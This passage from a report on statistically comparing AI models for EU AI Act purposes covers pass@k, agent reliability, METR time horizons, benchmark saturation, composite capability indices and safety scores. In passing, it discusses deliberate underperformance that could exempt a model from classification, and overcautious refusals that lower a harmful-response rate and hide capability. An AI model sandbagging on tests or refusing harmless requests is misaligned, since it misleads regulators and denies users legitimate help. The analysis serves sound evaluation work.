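|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 64% | 50% | 16% |
| 5 | 50% | 92.2% | 50% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 50% | 99.4% | 50% | 0.01% |

A scores higher with one attempt per task, but B overtakes it with two and solves nearly every task with ten (1 − 0.6¹⁰ = 99.4%). Pass@k suits most misuse questions, because an attacker who can retry easily and recognise a success would much prefer B. All-of-*k* success suits questions of dependability. For example, a company that wants an agent to process refunds unattended would prefer A, because it can find out which tasks A handles and give it only those.

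If A is the reference and B the candidate, a provider testing single attempts would find B 10 points less capable and claim that it is similarly safe. At ten attempts, B is 49 points more capable. *k* should therefore be an estimate of how many attempts a plausible attacker could make. If an attacker gets only one, for instance because a failed intrusion alerts the victim, a single-attempt score is the right one. Evaluators also have to choose *k* for attack success rates, which measure how often adversarial prompts produce a prohibited response.

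Estimating pass@k from exactly *k* runs per item gives a noisy result. Chen and colleagues, who tested OpenAI's early programming model Codex, instead generated *n* = 200 programs for each problem and counted the number *c* that worked. If someone picks *k* of the *n* runs at random, the chance that all of them are failures is the number of ways to pick *k* from the *n* − *c* failures, divided by the number of ways to pick *k* from all *n*. Subtracting this from one gives an unbiased estimate:

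pass@k = average over items of 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. With *c* = 3 successes in *n* = 10 runs and *k* = 5, the estimate is 1 − 21/252 = 91.7%. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − *c*/*n*)^*k* gives 83.2% and is too low on average. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the all-of-*k* score with a matching estimator, C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*). The simpler formula for this score, (*c*/*n*)^*k*, is too high on average, which makes a model look more dependable than it is.

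Both estimators require the runs to be independent attempts at the same item. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluators who instead plug in the number of test cases that a single program passed, which measures something else.

Pass@k also counts a problem as solved when any attempt works, even if the user can't tell which one. A fine-tuned version of Codex solved 37.7% of problems with one sample. With 100 samples, it solved 77.5% when the problem's own tests were used to choose the sample, but only 44.5% when the researchers chose the one the model gave the highest average probability. An attacker can easily check whether a stolen password works, but checking a recipe for a pathogen may take a laboratory and several months, so pass@100 overstates what the attacker gains in the second case.

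Scores also depend on the sampling settings. For one small version of Codex, the best temperature (the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are) was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for a hundred attempts. An evaluator who tests both models at a temperature suited to single attempts could underestimate what either can do with many attempts.

Real models fall between A and B. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, acting as a shop's customer service agent, completed about 61% of tasks in a single attempt and about 25% in all eight attempts. The second figure would have been about 2% if the model had a 61% chance on every task, and 61% if it had behaved like A. An evaluator cannot tell from a single-attempt score where a model lies between A and B, and so has to run each item several times and keep each item's results.

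### Reliability of agents

All-of-*k* success mixes two things, how often an agent succeeds and how much its results vary. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to separate them. Borrowing from aviation and nuclear engineering, they defined twelve measures in four groups:

- *Consistency* covers whether repeated runs give the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar amounts of time and money.
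- *Robustness* is the share of accuracy that survives tool failures, changed data formats or reworded instructions.
- *Predictability* is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results and separates its successes from its failures.
- *Safety* covers how often the agent breaks set constraints, such as checking a customer's identity, and how severe the violations are.

Outcome consistency for one item is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. Model A scores 1 and model B scores 0.04. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so the measure is meaningless unless accuracy is reported with it. The score also depends on the number of runs. With the five runs per item that Rabanser and colleagues used, B would average about 0.23, because so few runs often agree by chance. Evaluators should therefore give both models the same number of runs.

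Tests of 15 models on two benchmarks showed that reliability improved much less than accuracy across releases from early 2024 to mid-2026. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled tool failures well, but some did worse when the same request was reworded. Newer models' stated confidence matched their success rates more closely, but on one benchmark the newest models' confidence was no better at distinguishing successes from failures.

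These results support only a tentative comparison of two particular models. One benchmark had only 26 usable tasks, which gives a standard error of almost 10 points for an accuracy near 50%. Each benchmark also used a single harness (the software, tools and prompts through which a model runs). The overall reliability score is a plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers left out safety because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

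Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by members of the same group, asks NIST to make reliability a separate objective in its guidance on benchmark testing and to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement. That would help a regulator judge whether an agent is fit for unattended work. But greater reliability also makes an agent more useful to an attacker whose plan needs many steps to succeed in a row.

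### Time horizons

A percentage score is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the items are. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests what AI systems can do on their own, instead expresses a model's capability as a length of time. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person takes, not the time the model takes.

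Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the method:

1. Professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt the tasks against the clock. The tasks range from picking out a script file (3 seconds) to speeding up a trading simulator (8 hours) and beyond. A task's length *t* is the geometric mean of the successful times.
2. Each model attempts each task several times. METR converts any partial score into a success or failure, using a threshold that represents human performance.
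3. A logistic curve relates the chance of success to task length. It is equivalent to *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
4. At *t* = *h* the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. Solving the same equation for *p* = 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, *h* / 4^(1/β).

For example, the 80% horizon is 24 minutes when *h* = 120 minutes and β = 0.86. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were typically four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The two horizons can also rank models differently. A model with a 50% horizon of 100 minutes but a steeper curve (β = 1.4) would have a longer 80% horizon, at 37 minutes.

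Such reversals may often be noise. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that using a single slope for all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than using separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. With a single slope, the 50% and 80% rankings always agree.

The intervals are wide. METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, with a 95% interval from roughly 1 to 4.5 hours. METR computes such intervals by bootstrap, redrawing the families of related tasks, the tasks and the runs at random 10,000 times and refitting the curve each time. Most of the error is common to all models, since a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every horizon. Two models' intervals can therefore overlap heavily even when the data clearly separate the models. It is better to compute the ratio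 of the two horizons within each redraw and take the interval of that ratio.

This works only if both models attempted the same tasks. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose to about 214 minutes. The new figures mostly lay within the old intervals, but a provider's comparison of a candidate model's new figure with a reference model's old one could be off by half.

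The published intervals also leave out uncertainty in the human times, although for 29% of the tasks in the current suite METR had to use an expert's value instead of the usual average. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), found that allowing for error in the human times widened the intervals by 14%, and that counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The growth trend barely changed, which suggests that comparisons between models are more robust than the absolute figures.

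Nguyen and Fithian find that between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A margin that allowed a candidate a horizon up to 1.5 times the reference's would be stricter below 30 minutes than above.

### When the hard items run out

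A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models solve so many of its items that their scores no longer distinguish them. Suppose a candidate's odds of solving each item are 1.65 times the reference's. If the reference scores 50%, the candidate scores about 62%, and an ordinary test on 500 items detects the gap about 98% of the time. If the reference scores 98%, the candidate scores only 98.8% with the same advantage, and the test detects the gap about 16% of the time. A 3-point margin is no safeguard at that level, because even a perfect candidate would score only 2 points above the reference.

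*February 2026 progress report* (METR, 2026) called METR's own suite nearly saturated only weeks after its expansion. In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its running chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Fitting a curve to locate a 50% horizon requires tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves, and the longest tasks in the suite took people about 30 hours. Two models with horizons above 16 hours could therefore differ greatly without the suite measuring the difference reliably.

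In November, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Tasks like this leave plenty of room for higher scores, but the scores depend on human judgment, which costs more and varies between judges.

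Saturation helps some providers and hurts others. A provider contesting the presumption of high-impact capabilities will rarely be able to show a shortfall on a saturated benchmark. A provider claiming that its candidate is similarly safe benefits, as it does from any test that cannot detect a difference. The AI Office should worry most about the second case, and it has several options:

- It can refuse to count a benchmark towards a claim of similar safety once the reference scores above a set level, such as 90%, or once the benchmark fails to separate the reference from a model known to be stronger.
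- It can require harder items and keep some in reserve, unpublished. If the evaluator selects the hard part of an existing benchmark, the selection should rest on human times or on the results of other models. Keeping only the items that the reference failed would make almost any candidate look more capable than it.
- It can reduce the number of attempts, the time or the tools that both models get. Scores fall and differences reappear, but the test then measures performance under those limits, which a well-funded attacker may not face.
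- It can treat a result at the ceiling as a lower bound. "At least 16 hours" for both models would then support no claim of similarity, and the provider would have to do the full assessment.

An evaluator can also combine many benchmarks into one index, in which harder tests take over as easier ones saturate.

### Ratings from human votes

Some rankings avoid fixed items altogether. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known platform of this kind, later renamed LMArena, a user types any prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The *Bradley–Terry model* turns these votes into ratings. It gives each model a single strength *R* and assumes that model *i* beats model *j* with probability

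1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ⱼ − *R*ᵢ)/400))

A computer then finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Equal ratings mean an even chance of winning, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 means about 91%. Only the differences between ratings matter, because adding 50 points to every rating would change none of the predictions.

The width of the interval depends mainly on the number of votes. For two evenly matched models compared directly in 1,000 votes without ties, the standard error of the rating difference is about 11 points, and the 95% interval extends about 22 points each way. With 10,000 votes, the interval extends about 7 points each way. The interval accounts only for chance variation in the votes, not for unrepresentative users, voters who prefer long and neatly formatted answers, or the possibility that one model is better at code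 and the other at poetry, which a single strength cannot represent.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, criticised LMArena for letting some companies test many private variants of a model and publish only the best result. They counted 27 variants that Meta tested before it released Llama 4. Even if 27 variants were equally good, the highest score among them would on average be about two standard errors too high, or roughly 22 points with 1,000 votes per variant. LMArena replied that it invited all providers to submit models, and that one provider's decision to run more tests did not make the process unfair to another. It also argued that publishing scores for unreleased models was pointless because the public could not try them.

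The reply addresses access better than it addresses selection. Reporting the best of many noisy results creates a bias that an open invitation doesn't remove. Calculating the rating only from votes cast after the variant is chosen would remove it. Even then, a company with 27 tries can find the variant that voters truly like best, and their preference may be weak evidence of that variant's other abilities.

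Public preference votes are weak evidence for most of the comparisons in EU law. Few users could judge whether instructions for making a toxin would work, and a model that refuses to give them may lose the vote. The method could still be useful to a regulator if specialists voted instead. They would compare answers from the candidate model and the reference model to the same dangerous questions, without knowing which model wrote which, and vote for the answer that would help an attacker more.

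## Combined capability scores and measures of changed behaviour

Article 51 of the AI Act concerns a model's capabilities in general, so a regulator needs a way to combine results from different benchmarks. For example, a candidate model may beat the reference model in mathematics and trail it in programming. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) sets out a combined score that would decide such cases. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published the study in October 2025 as the opinion of outside experts, so it is not Commission policy. The study also leaves open whether its method is suitable for classifying models as having systemic risk.

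### One score from several benchmarks

The proposed basket has six benchmarks. Four consist of questions or short problems:

- MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, with ten options each.
- GPQA-diamond is the set of difficult science questions that NIST also used.
- MATH-level-5 is the hardest of five levels in a collection of mathematics problems.
- HumanEval contains the programming problems on which Chen and colleagues tested Codex.

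The other two, SWE-bench Verified and MLE-Bench, give agents longer tasks in software and machine-learning engineering.

Hobbhahn and colleagues want benchmarks that are widely accepted, publicly available, not saturated and different enough from one another to cover a broad range of skills. They count a benchmark as saturated when the three most capable models are within one percentage point of its ceiling. Running a benchmark should also require no more than about $1,000 and three days of one engineer's time. They therefore suggest using only 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, although the score of a model that solves half of those 50 tasks has a standard error of 7 percentage points.

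Their worked example uses the first four benchmarks and 33 models. The calculation has four steps:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Standardise each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, which measures how widely the models' scores spread. A value of +1 then means one standard deviation better than the average model in the table, whatever the benchmark.
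3. Find the *first principal component*. This is the weighted sum of the standardised scores that spreads the models out as much as possible, given that the squares of the weights add up to one. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret this sum as general capability.
4. Rewrite the weights so that they apply to raw scores between 0 and 1.

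The result is

score = 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The example sets the threshold for high-impact capabilities at 0.99, the score of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A candidate model with that score or higher would qualify.

The first component accounts for 69% of the variation in the standardised scores, so nearly a third of the differences between models are lost. Because the four weights are almost equal before step 4, Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version that is close to a plain average, on which GPT-4o gets 63.8%. They expect it to lose little accuracy, and it would be much easier to explain to a court.

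### Where the threshold falls

The choice of reference model matters more than the details of the formula. With GPT-4o as the threshold, 9 of the 33 models in the table qualify, including GPT-4o itself. With OpenAI's o1-preview, only 2 do. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave this choice to the regulator and call their own use of GPT-4o arbitrary. By July 2025, they considered OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic reference models.

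One proposal is to revise the benchmarks, the threshold and the test instructions every six months, setting the threshold between the least capable of the "most advanced" models and the most capable of the rest. But the regulator would first need to know which models are "most advanced", and the formula can't be used to identify them.

A weighted sum also lets strengths offset weaknesses. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scores 1.11, above GPT-4o, because its 13-point lead in mathematics outweighs its lower scores on MMLU-Pro and HumanEval. A regulator that adopts the formula therefore counts such a model as matching the reference, although the Act does not explain how to treat a mixed result.

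To avoid the cost of fully testing weaker models, the study proposes three stages, with cut-offs that are only illustrative. The first stage removes models that score below 65% on MMLU-Pro. The second removes models that score below 40% on GPQA-diamond "and" 45% on MATH-level-5, and only the remaining models take the other tests in the third. The study doesn't make clear whether the second stage removes models that miss either cut-off or only those that miss both. A model exactly as capable as GPT-4o would be removed by chance about 16% of the time if one miss is enough, but less than 1% of the time if it takes two.

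Several of the benchmarks have become too easy for the strongest models. Hobbhahn and colleagues suspected in 2025 that HumanEval was saturated and that MMLU-Pro was close. In their table, OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, scored 97% on HumanEval and 95% on MATH-level-5, which leaves very little room for the much stronger models of 2026. The top score on GPQA-diamond was 72%, but newer models have closed most of the gap to 100%. The one-point rule may be slow to detect saturation, because mistakes in the answer key can keep even the best models more than a point below 100%. The study would let the regulator lower the ceiling in such cases.

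### How much of the score is noise

The threshold rule does not account for the uncertainty in 0.99 and 1.10, which is easy to estimate from the number of items in each benchmark. The next table gives each benchmark's standard error for a model with GPT-4o's score. Multiplying that standard error by the benchmark's weight gives its effect on the combined score.

| Benchmark | Items | GPT-4o's score | Standard error | Weight | Effect on the combined score |
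|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 73.5% | 0.4 points | 2.60 | 0.010 |
| GPQA-diamond | 198 | 43.9% | 3.5 points | 3.27 | 0.115 |
| MATH-level-5 | 1,324 | 47.6% | 1.4 points | 2.30 | 0.032 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 90.2% | 2.3 points | 1.98 | 0.046 |

If the errors are independent, the standard error of the combined score is √(0.010² + 0.115² + 0.032² + 0.046²) ≈ 0.13. GPQA-diamond alone accounts for about 80% of the variance because it has few items and the largest weight. Its weight is large because models' scores differ less on it than on the other three benchmarks, so standardisation scales them up more. Replacing GPQA-diamond with 1,000 equally difficult questions would cut the combined standard error to about 0.08.

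A model with a score of 1.10 therefore has a 95% interval from about 0.85 to 1.35, with the threshold well inside it. A model with a true score of 0.99 would score 1.10 or higher about one time in five. Seven fewer correct answers on GPQA-diamond would put the candidate below the threshold.

This calculation assumes that the threshold is a fixed number. If the legal question is whether the candidate matches GPT-4o, the calculation must also include the uncertainty in GPT-4o's score. If the two scores' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.18, and the interval runs from −0.25 to +0.47. Comparing the two models' answers question by question would usually narrow this interval. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend averaging three runs on every benchmark except MMLU-Pro, which reduces the error from variation between runs but not the item error that matters for generalised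 accuracy.

A guard band of 1.645 standard errors on each side would leave scores between about 0.78 and 1.20 undecided. Besides GPT-4o, three models in the table fall in that range: Qwen2.5-72B at 1.11, Mistral Large at 0.94 and GPT-4o mini at 0.80. A provider contesting the presumption of high-impact capabilities would need a score below 0.78, and a regulator trying to prove those capabilities would need one above 1.20.

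Hobbhahn and colleagues tested the method's robustness differently, by perturbing the data and using Kendall correlation to measure how much the ranking of the 33 models changed.

| Disturbance | Kendall correlation with the original ranking |
|---|---|
| Random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 points in every score | 0.97 |
| Random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points | 0.91 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
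| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| 20 of the 33 models removed | 0.98 |
| 30 of the 33 models removed | 0.81 |

The researchers concluded that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, though they called the tests preliminary. The results show that the broad ranking hardly depends on which models are included, but they are less informative about classification. The 33 scores range from −4.0 to 3.1, so most pairs of models are too far apart to change places, whereas a legal threshold matters most for the few models near it. An error of 2.5 points in every benchmark changes the combined score by about 0.13, the same as the ordinary sampling error calculated above, although the researchers describe their random errors as large.

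The table also shows how a faulty test can distort a score. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from last with −2.66 because it kept running out of tokens (the units of text that models read and write) before giving an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge this and present the table as an illustration. In a real classification, the same fault would have exempted the model. Deliberate underperformance would have the same effect, so they propose detailed test instructions and would let a regulator's higher result override the provider's.

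### Item response theory and the Epoch index

The main alternative comes from education, where examiners often compare students who took different exams. *Item response theory* places each student's ability and each question's difficulty on the same scale. A student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. In the common two-parameter version, each question also has a slope, which determines how quickly the chance of a correct answer rises with ability.

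Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applies this idea to whole benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current equation:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, which determines how steeply the expected score rises with capability. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. The expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. A 3-percentage-point difference in accuracy near the middle of the curve therefore corresponds to about 0.6 index points on ARC-AGI and 1.5 on WeirdML.

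The index can compare models that have never taken the same test, provided other models link the tests. Suppose two benchmarks, X and Y, both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on X and 27% on Y, so Y is 10 points harder than X. Model B takes only X and scores 27%, which puts it 10 points below A. Model C takes only Y and scores 50%, which puts it 10 points above A and therefore 20 points above B. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the same kind of linking across 41 benchmarks, with all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes estimated together.

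The Epoch equation handles saturation better than the principal-component score, in which a one-point gain on GPQA-diamond adds 0.033 whether the model goes from 50% to 51% or from 98% to 99%. In the Epoch equation, the second gain indicates a much larger increase in capability. That increase is also much harder to measure. On a benchmark of 500 items with a slope of 0.1, sampling error alone gives a standard error of about 0.9 index points for a model that scores 50%, 2.1 for one that scores 95% and 4.5 for one that scores 99%. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

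The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a related trade-off in benchmark design. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally difficult measures precisely, but only within a narrow range of capability. Varying the difficulty widely extends that range but makes the measurement less precise at any one level. A regulator with a known threshold would do best with many questions near that threshold.

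For each model, Epoch AI reports a 90% credible interval, a range that contains the model's capability with 90% probability, given the data and the statistical assumptions. The next table gives six examples from its list of models released up to August 2026.

| Model | Release | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2 to 130.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 129.1 | 122.9 to 130.7 |
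| Mistral Large 2 | November 2024 | 128.8 | 124.4 to 130.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |

The first three models are near the threshold in the Joint Research Centre study, and the Epoch index does not clearly separate them either. It also does not clearly separate the three models from 2026. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. The interval for Claude Opus 5 is 5.8 points wide, which is more than a doubling by that conversion. As with METR's time horizons, overlapping intervals do not show whether two models differ, so an evaluator needs an interval for the difference itself.

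A regulator should not compare index values from different editions. Only differences on the scale are meaningful, and Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models therefore have no uncertainty interval, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, all values are estimated again when new results arrive, so a model's value can change without anyone retesting it. For example, GPT-5 nano has a value of 141.1 in the 2026 list but 138.8 at its "high" reasoning setting in another Epoch AI dataset. That gap of 2.3 points equals about two months of progress at the frontier, where the index has been rising by 14 points a year. A threshold of "at least 150" in a regulatory decision could therefore represent a different level of capability after the next update.

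The regulator could avoid this by freezing the difficulties and slopes from one edition and estimating only the capabilities of the candidate and the reference. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* already uses this method to calculate separate values for mathematics and software engineering. When a benchmark saturates, the regulator could add a harder one, link it to the old scale using models tested on both benchmarks, and keep the same threshold. The principal-component method doesn't allow this, because a new basket of benchmarks produces a new scale, but it does let a provider check its own result with simple arithmetic.

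The general index is also a poor guide to specific dangers. A specialised model can be very capable in its own field and still score low. The index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 for a separate cyber index. Many of the scores come from developers' own reports, which may be selective, although Epoch also runs its own evaluations and collects independent results. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. If so, the index overstates how close those models are to the frontier.

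### Capability profiles of modified models

A single capability score can stay the same even when the model changes a great deal. This matters when a company fine-tunes someone else's model and has to decide whether the result is a new model, which would bring its own duties. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes two ways to measure the change.

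The first compares *capability profiles*, which list a model's ability levels in several areas. A companion study for the Joint Research Centre describes how to measure them. A language model follows written rubrics to label each test item with the level of each ability it demands. For each ability, the evaluator then finds the level at which the tested model succeeds half the time, leaving out items that are harder in some other respect. The study concentrates on four areas: attention and search; comprehension and expression; learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. The labelled test set has more than 16,000 items.

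The *L1 distance* between an original profile and a modified one is the sum of the absolute changes in all areas, and the *maximum distance* is the largest single change. For example, if one modification raises reasoning by 0.8 levels and changes two other areas by 0.1 each, and another changes all four areas by 0.25, both have an L1 distance of 1.0, but their maximum distances are 0.8 and 0.25.

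Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the L1 distance because it covers every area and because successive changes add up. If one round of training raises reasoning by 0.5 levels and the next raises comprehension by 0.5, the L1 distance from the original is 1.0, while the maximum distance is still 0.5. A company would therefore gain nothing by splitting a large modification into small steps, as long as the evaluator always compares the result with the original. The maximum distance better suits a rule that no single ability may change by more than a set amount.

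Measurement error inflates both distances, since neither can be negative. If the estimated change in each area has a standard error of 0.1 levels, two identical models will have an average L1 distance of about 0.32. Neither distance shows whether a capability rose or fell. A model that has lost 0.8 levels of reasoning is as far from the original as one that has gained 0.8, though only the gain is likely to make it more dangerous.

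A profile also misses anything outside its four areas. The companion study chose them from a list of 14 that includes planning and social interaction, both relevant to two risks in the Code, loss of control of a model and harmful manipulation. Training that removes a model's refusals may leave its abilities intact, and the profile would then show no change. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's tendencies, and hence its risks, can change while its capabilities do not. They suggest adding tendencies to the profile but leave this to future work.

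### Agreement item by item

Their second measure compares the two models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. *Chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement* (CAPA) corrects for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over the questions. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies. If both accuracies are 0.75 and each question has four options, two unrelated models are both right with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. They are both wrong with probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, and in those cases they pick the same wrong option a third of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.5625 + 0.0625/3 = 0.583. If observed agreement is 0.80,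 CAPA is (0.80 − 0.583)/(1 − 0.583) ≈ 0.52. A value of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

CAPA can detect changes that a capability profile misses. In the example, the modified model might fail a tenth of the questions that the original got right and correctly answer an equal number that the original got wrong, while giving the same wrong answers as the original on the questions that both get wrong. Its accuracy would be unchanged, and so would its profile if the two sets of questions were equally difficult, but the model would clearly have changed for a company that relied on the lost answers.

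But CAPA does not distinguish such a reshuffle from a gain in capability. Suppose a modification raises accuracy from 70% to 90% by correcting 20 of every 100 answers and leaving the others alone. The two versions again agree on 80% of the questions, and CAPA is about 0.44, close to the 0.52 for the model whose accuracy did not change. An evaluator concerned about risk would consider the gain in accuracy much more important than the reshuffle.

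The full version of CAPA uses the probabilities that a model assigns to each option, so a model's CAPA with an exact copy of itself can be 0. This happens, for example, if the model gives the right answer a probability of 75% on every question and divides the rest equally among the other three options. Its agreement with the copy is then 0.583, the same as chance agreement. Real models are surer of some answers than of others, which raises the value, but an evaluator still has to calculate the original model's CAPA with itself before interpreting a low value as evidence of change. A discrete version counts only the answers given. It avoids the problem if the model always gives the same answer to the same question, but it discards information about how sure the model is.

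CAPA also depends heavily on the choice of benchmark and works best for multiple-choice questions. An extension to open answers assumes that there are infinitely many wrong answers, so two models never make the same mistake by chance. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that nobody has tested this extension. CAPA is therefore of little use for agents, whose answers are long sequences of actions.

Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles because the Act defines general-purpose models by the wide range of tasks they can do, and covering that range item by item would require an enormous collection of benchmarks. Capability profiles are a reasonable choice for deciding whether a model has changed broadly. For a model fine-tuned on virology or cyberattacks, agreement on questions from that field is more likely to reveal the change, and comparing accuracy would then show whether the model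 has become more capable.

### The missing threshold

Pacchiardi and colleagues do not specify how much a model must change to count as a new one. They regard this as mainly a policy choice, because no natural boundary separates a modified model from a distinct one. They also lack data on how many modified models each threshold would cover. A very low threshold could impose duties on thousands of small developers who fine-tune open models, while a very high one could exempt almost all of them.

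The AI Office could gather some of the missing data by measuring the distance between pairs of models whose status is not in dispute. Repeated tests of the same model would show how much distance noise alone can produce. Minor updates and successive major releases would give typical distances for small and large changes. A threshold between these two sets of distances would be easy to defend if they were clearly separated, but if they overlapped, the measure would be unsuitable as the sole criterion.

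Testing every modified model in this way would be expensive, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider indirect measures, such as the modification's cost, its compute, and the amount and variety of its training data. The Commission's rule of one third of the original compute is one such measure, but the same amount of compute can have very different effects. Low-rank adaptation, for example, trains a small number of added parameters and costs much less than retraining the whole model, and removing skills is much easier than adding them.

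The study therefore proposes an experiment for each common method of modification. Researchers would apply the method to several models at different strengths, measure how far the capability profiles move, and check whether compute or another indirect measure predicts that distance. For compression, they might store a model's parameters with 8, 6 and 4 bits of precision and profile each version. A threshold for the profile would translate into one for compute only if the prediction is good enough.

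## Safety scores and rare failures

Training that removes a model's refusals can leave its capability scores unchanged. Safety scores instead measure what a model does when someone asks for help with something harmful, or when it works on a task without supervision. Most of them are one of four rates:

- The *harmful-response rate* is the share of plainly worded harmful requests that the model goes along with.
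- The *attack success rate* is the share of adversarial attempts, in which a tester tries to get past the model's safeguards, that draw a prohibited response.
- The *wrongful refusal rate* is the share of acceptable requests that the model turns down.
- A *propensity rate* is the share of runs in which the model does something unwanted that nobody asked for, such as cheating on a task.

### Safety bought with refusals

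A model that refuses every request has a harmful-response rate of zero. It is harder to spot a model that lowers its rate by refusing only some harmless requests. Suppose a model gives each request a suspicion score and refuses if the score is above a cut-off the provider chooses. Scores average 0 for harmless requests and 3 for harmful ones, and in both groups they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

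| Cut-off | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 1.0 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 30.9% |

Lowering the cut-off from 1.5 to 0.5 reduces the harmful-response rate by a factor of 11, but it doesn't make the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A model that was better at telling them apart, with harmful requests scoring 4 on average, could bring both the harmful-response rate and the rate of refusing harmless requests down to 2.3%. An evaluator who sees only the harmful-response rate can't distinguish these two kinds of improvement, so a comparison has to report both rates for both models.

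The tested version of an overcautious model does help fewer criminals, but a provider whose customers complain about refusals has a strong incentive to raise the cut-off after the assessment. Refusals can also hide capability. A candidate that declines a fifth of the questions on a virology benchmark will appear less capable than the reference, although anyone who fine-tunes the refusals away can use its full capability. Capability tests should therefore use a version with as few refusals as possible.

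The requests that a test labels harmful also have to be harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier comparison of attack methods. Some asked for tips on adult dating apps or how subscriptions to adult websites work. The models in that comparison had complied with 31% to 52% of the prompts without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one of the ten prompts about political activities. They considered seven of the others borderline and two harmless. When a test counts harmless prompts as harmful, a model that refuses them gets a better safety score than one that answers them.

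### When attack success rates are comparable

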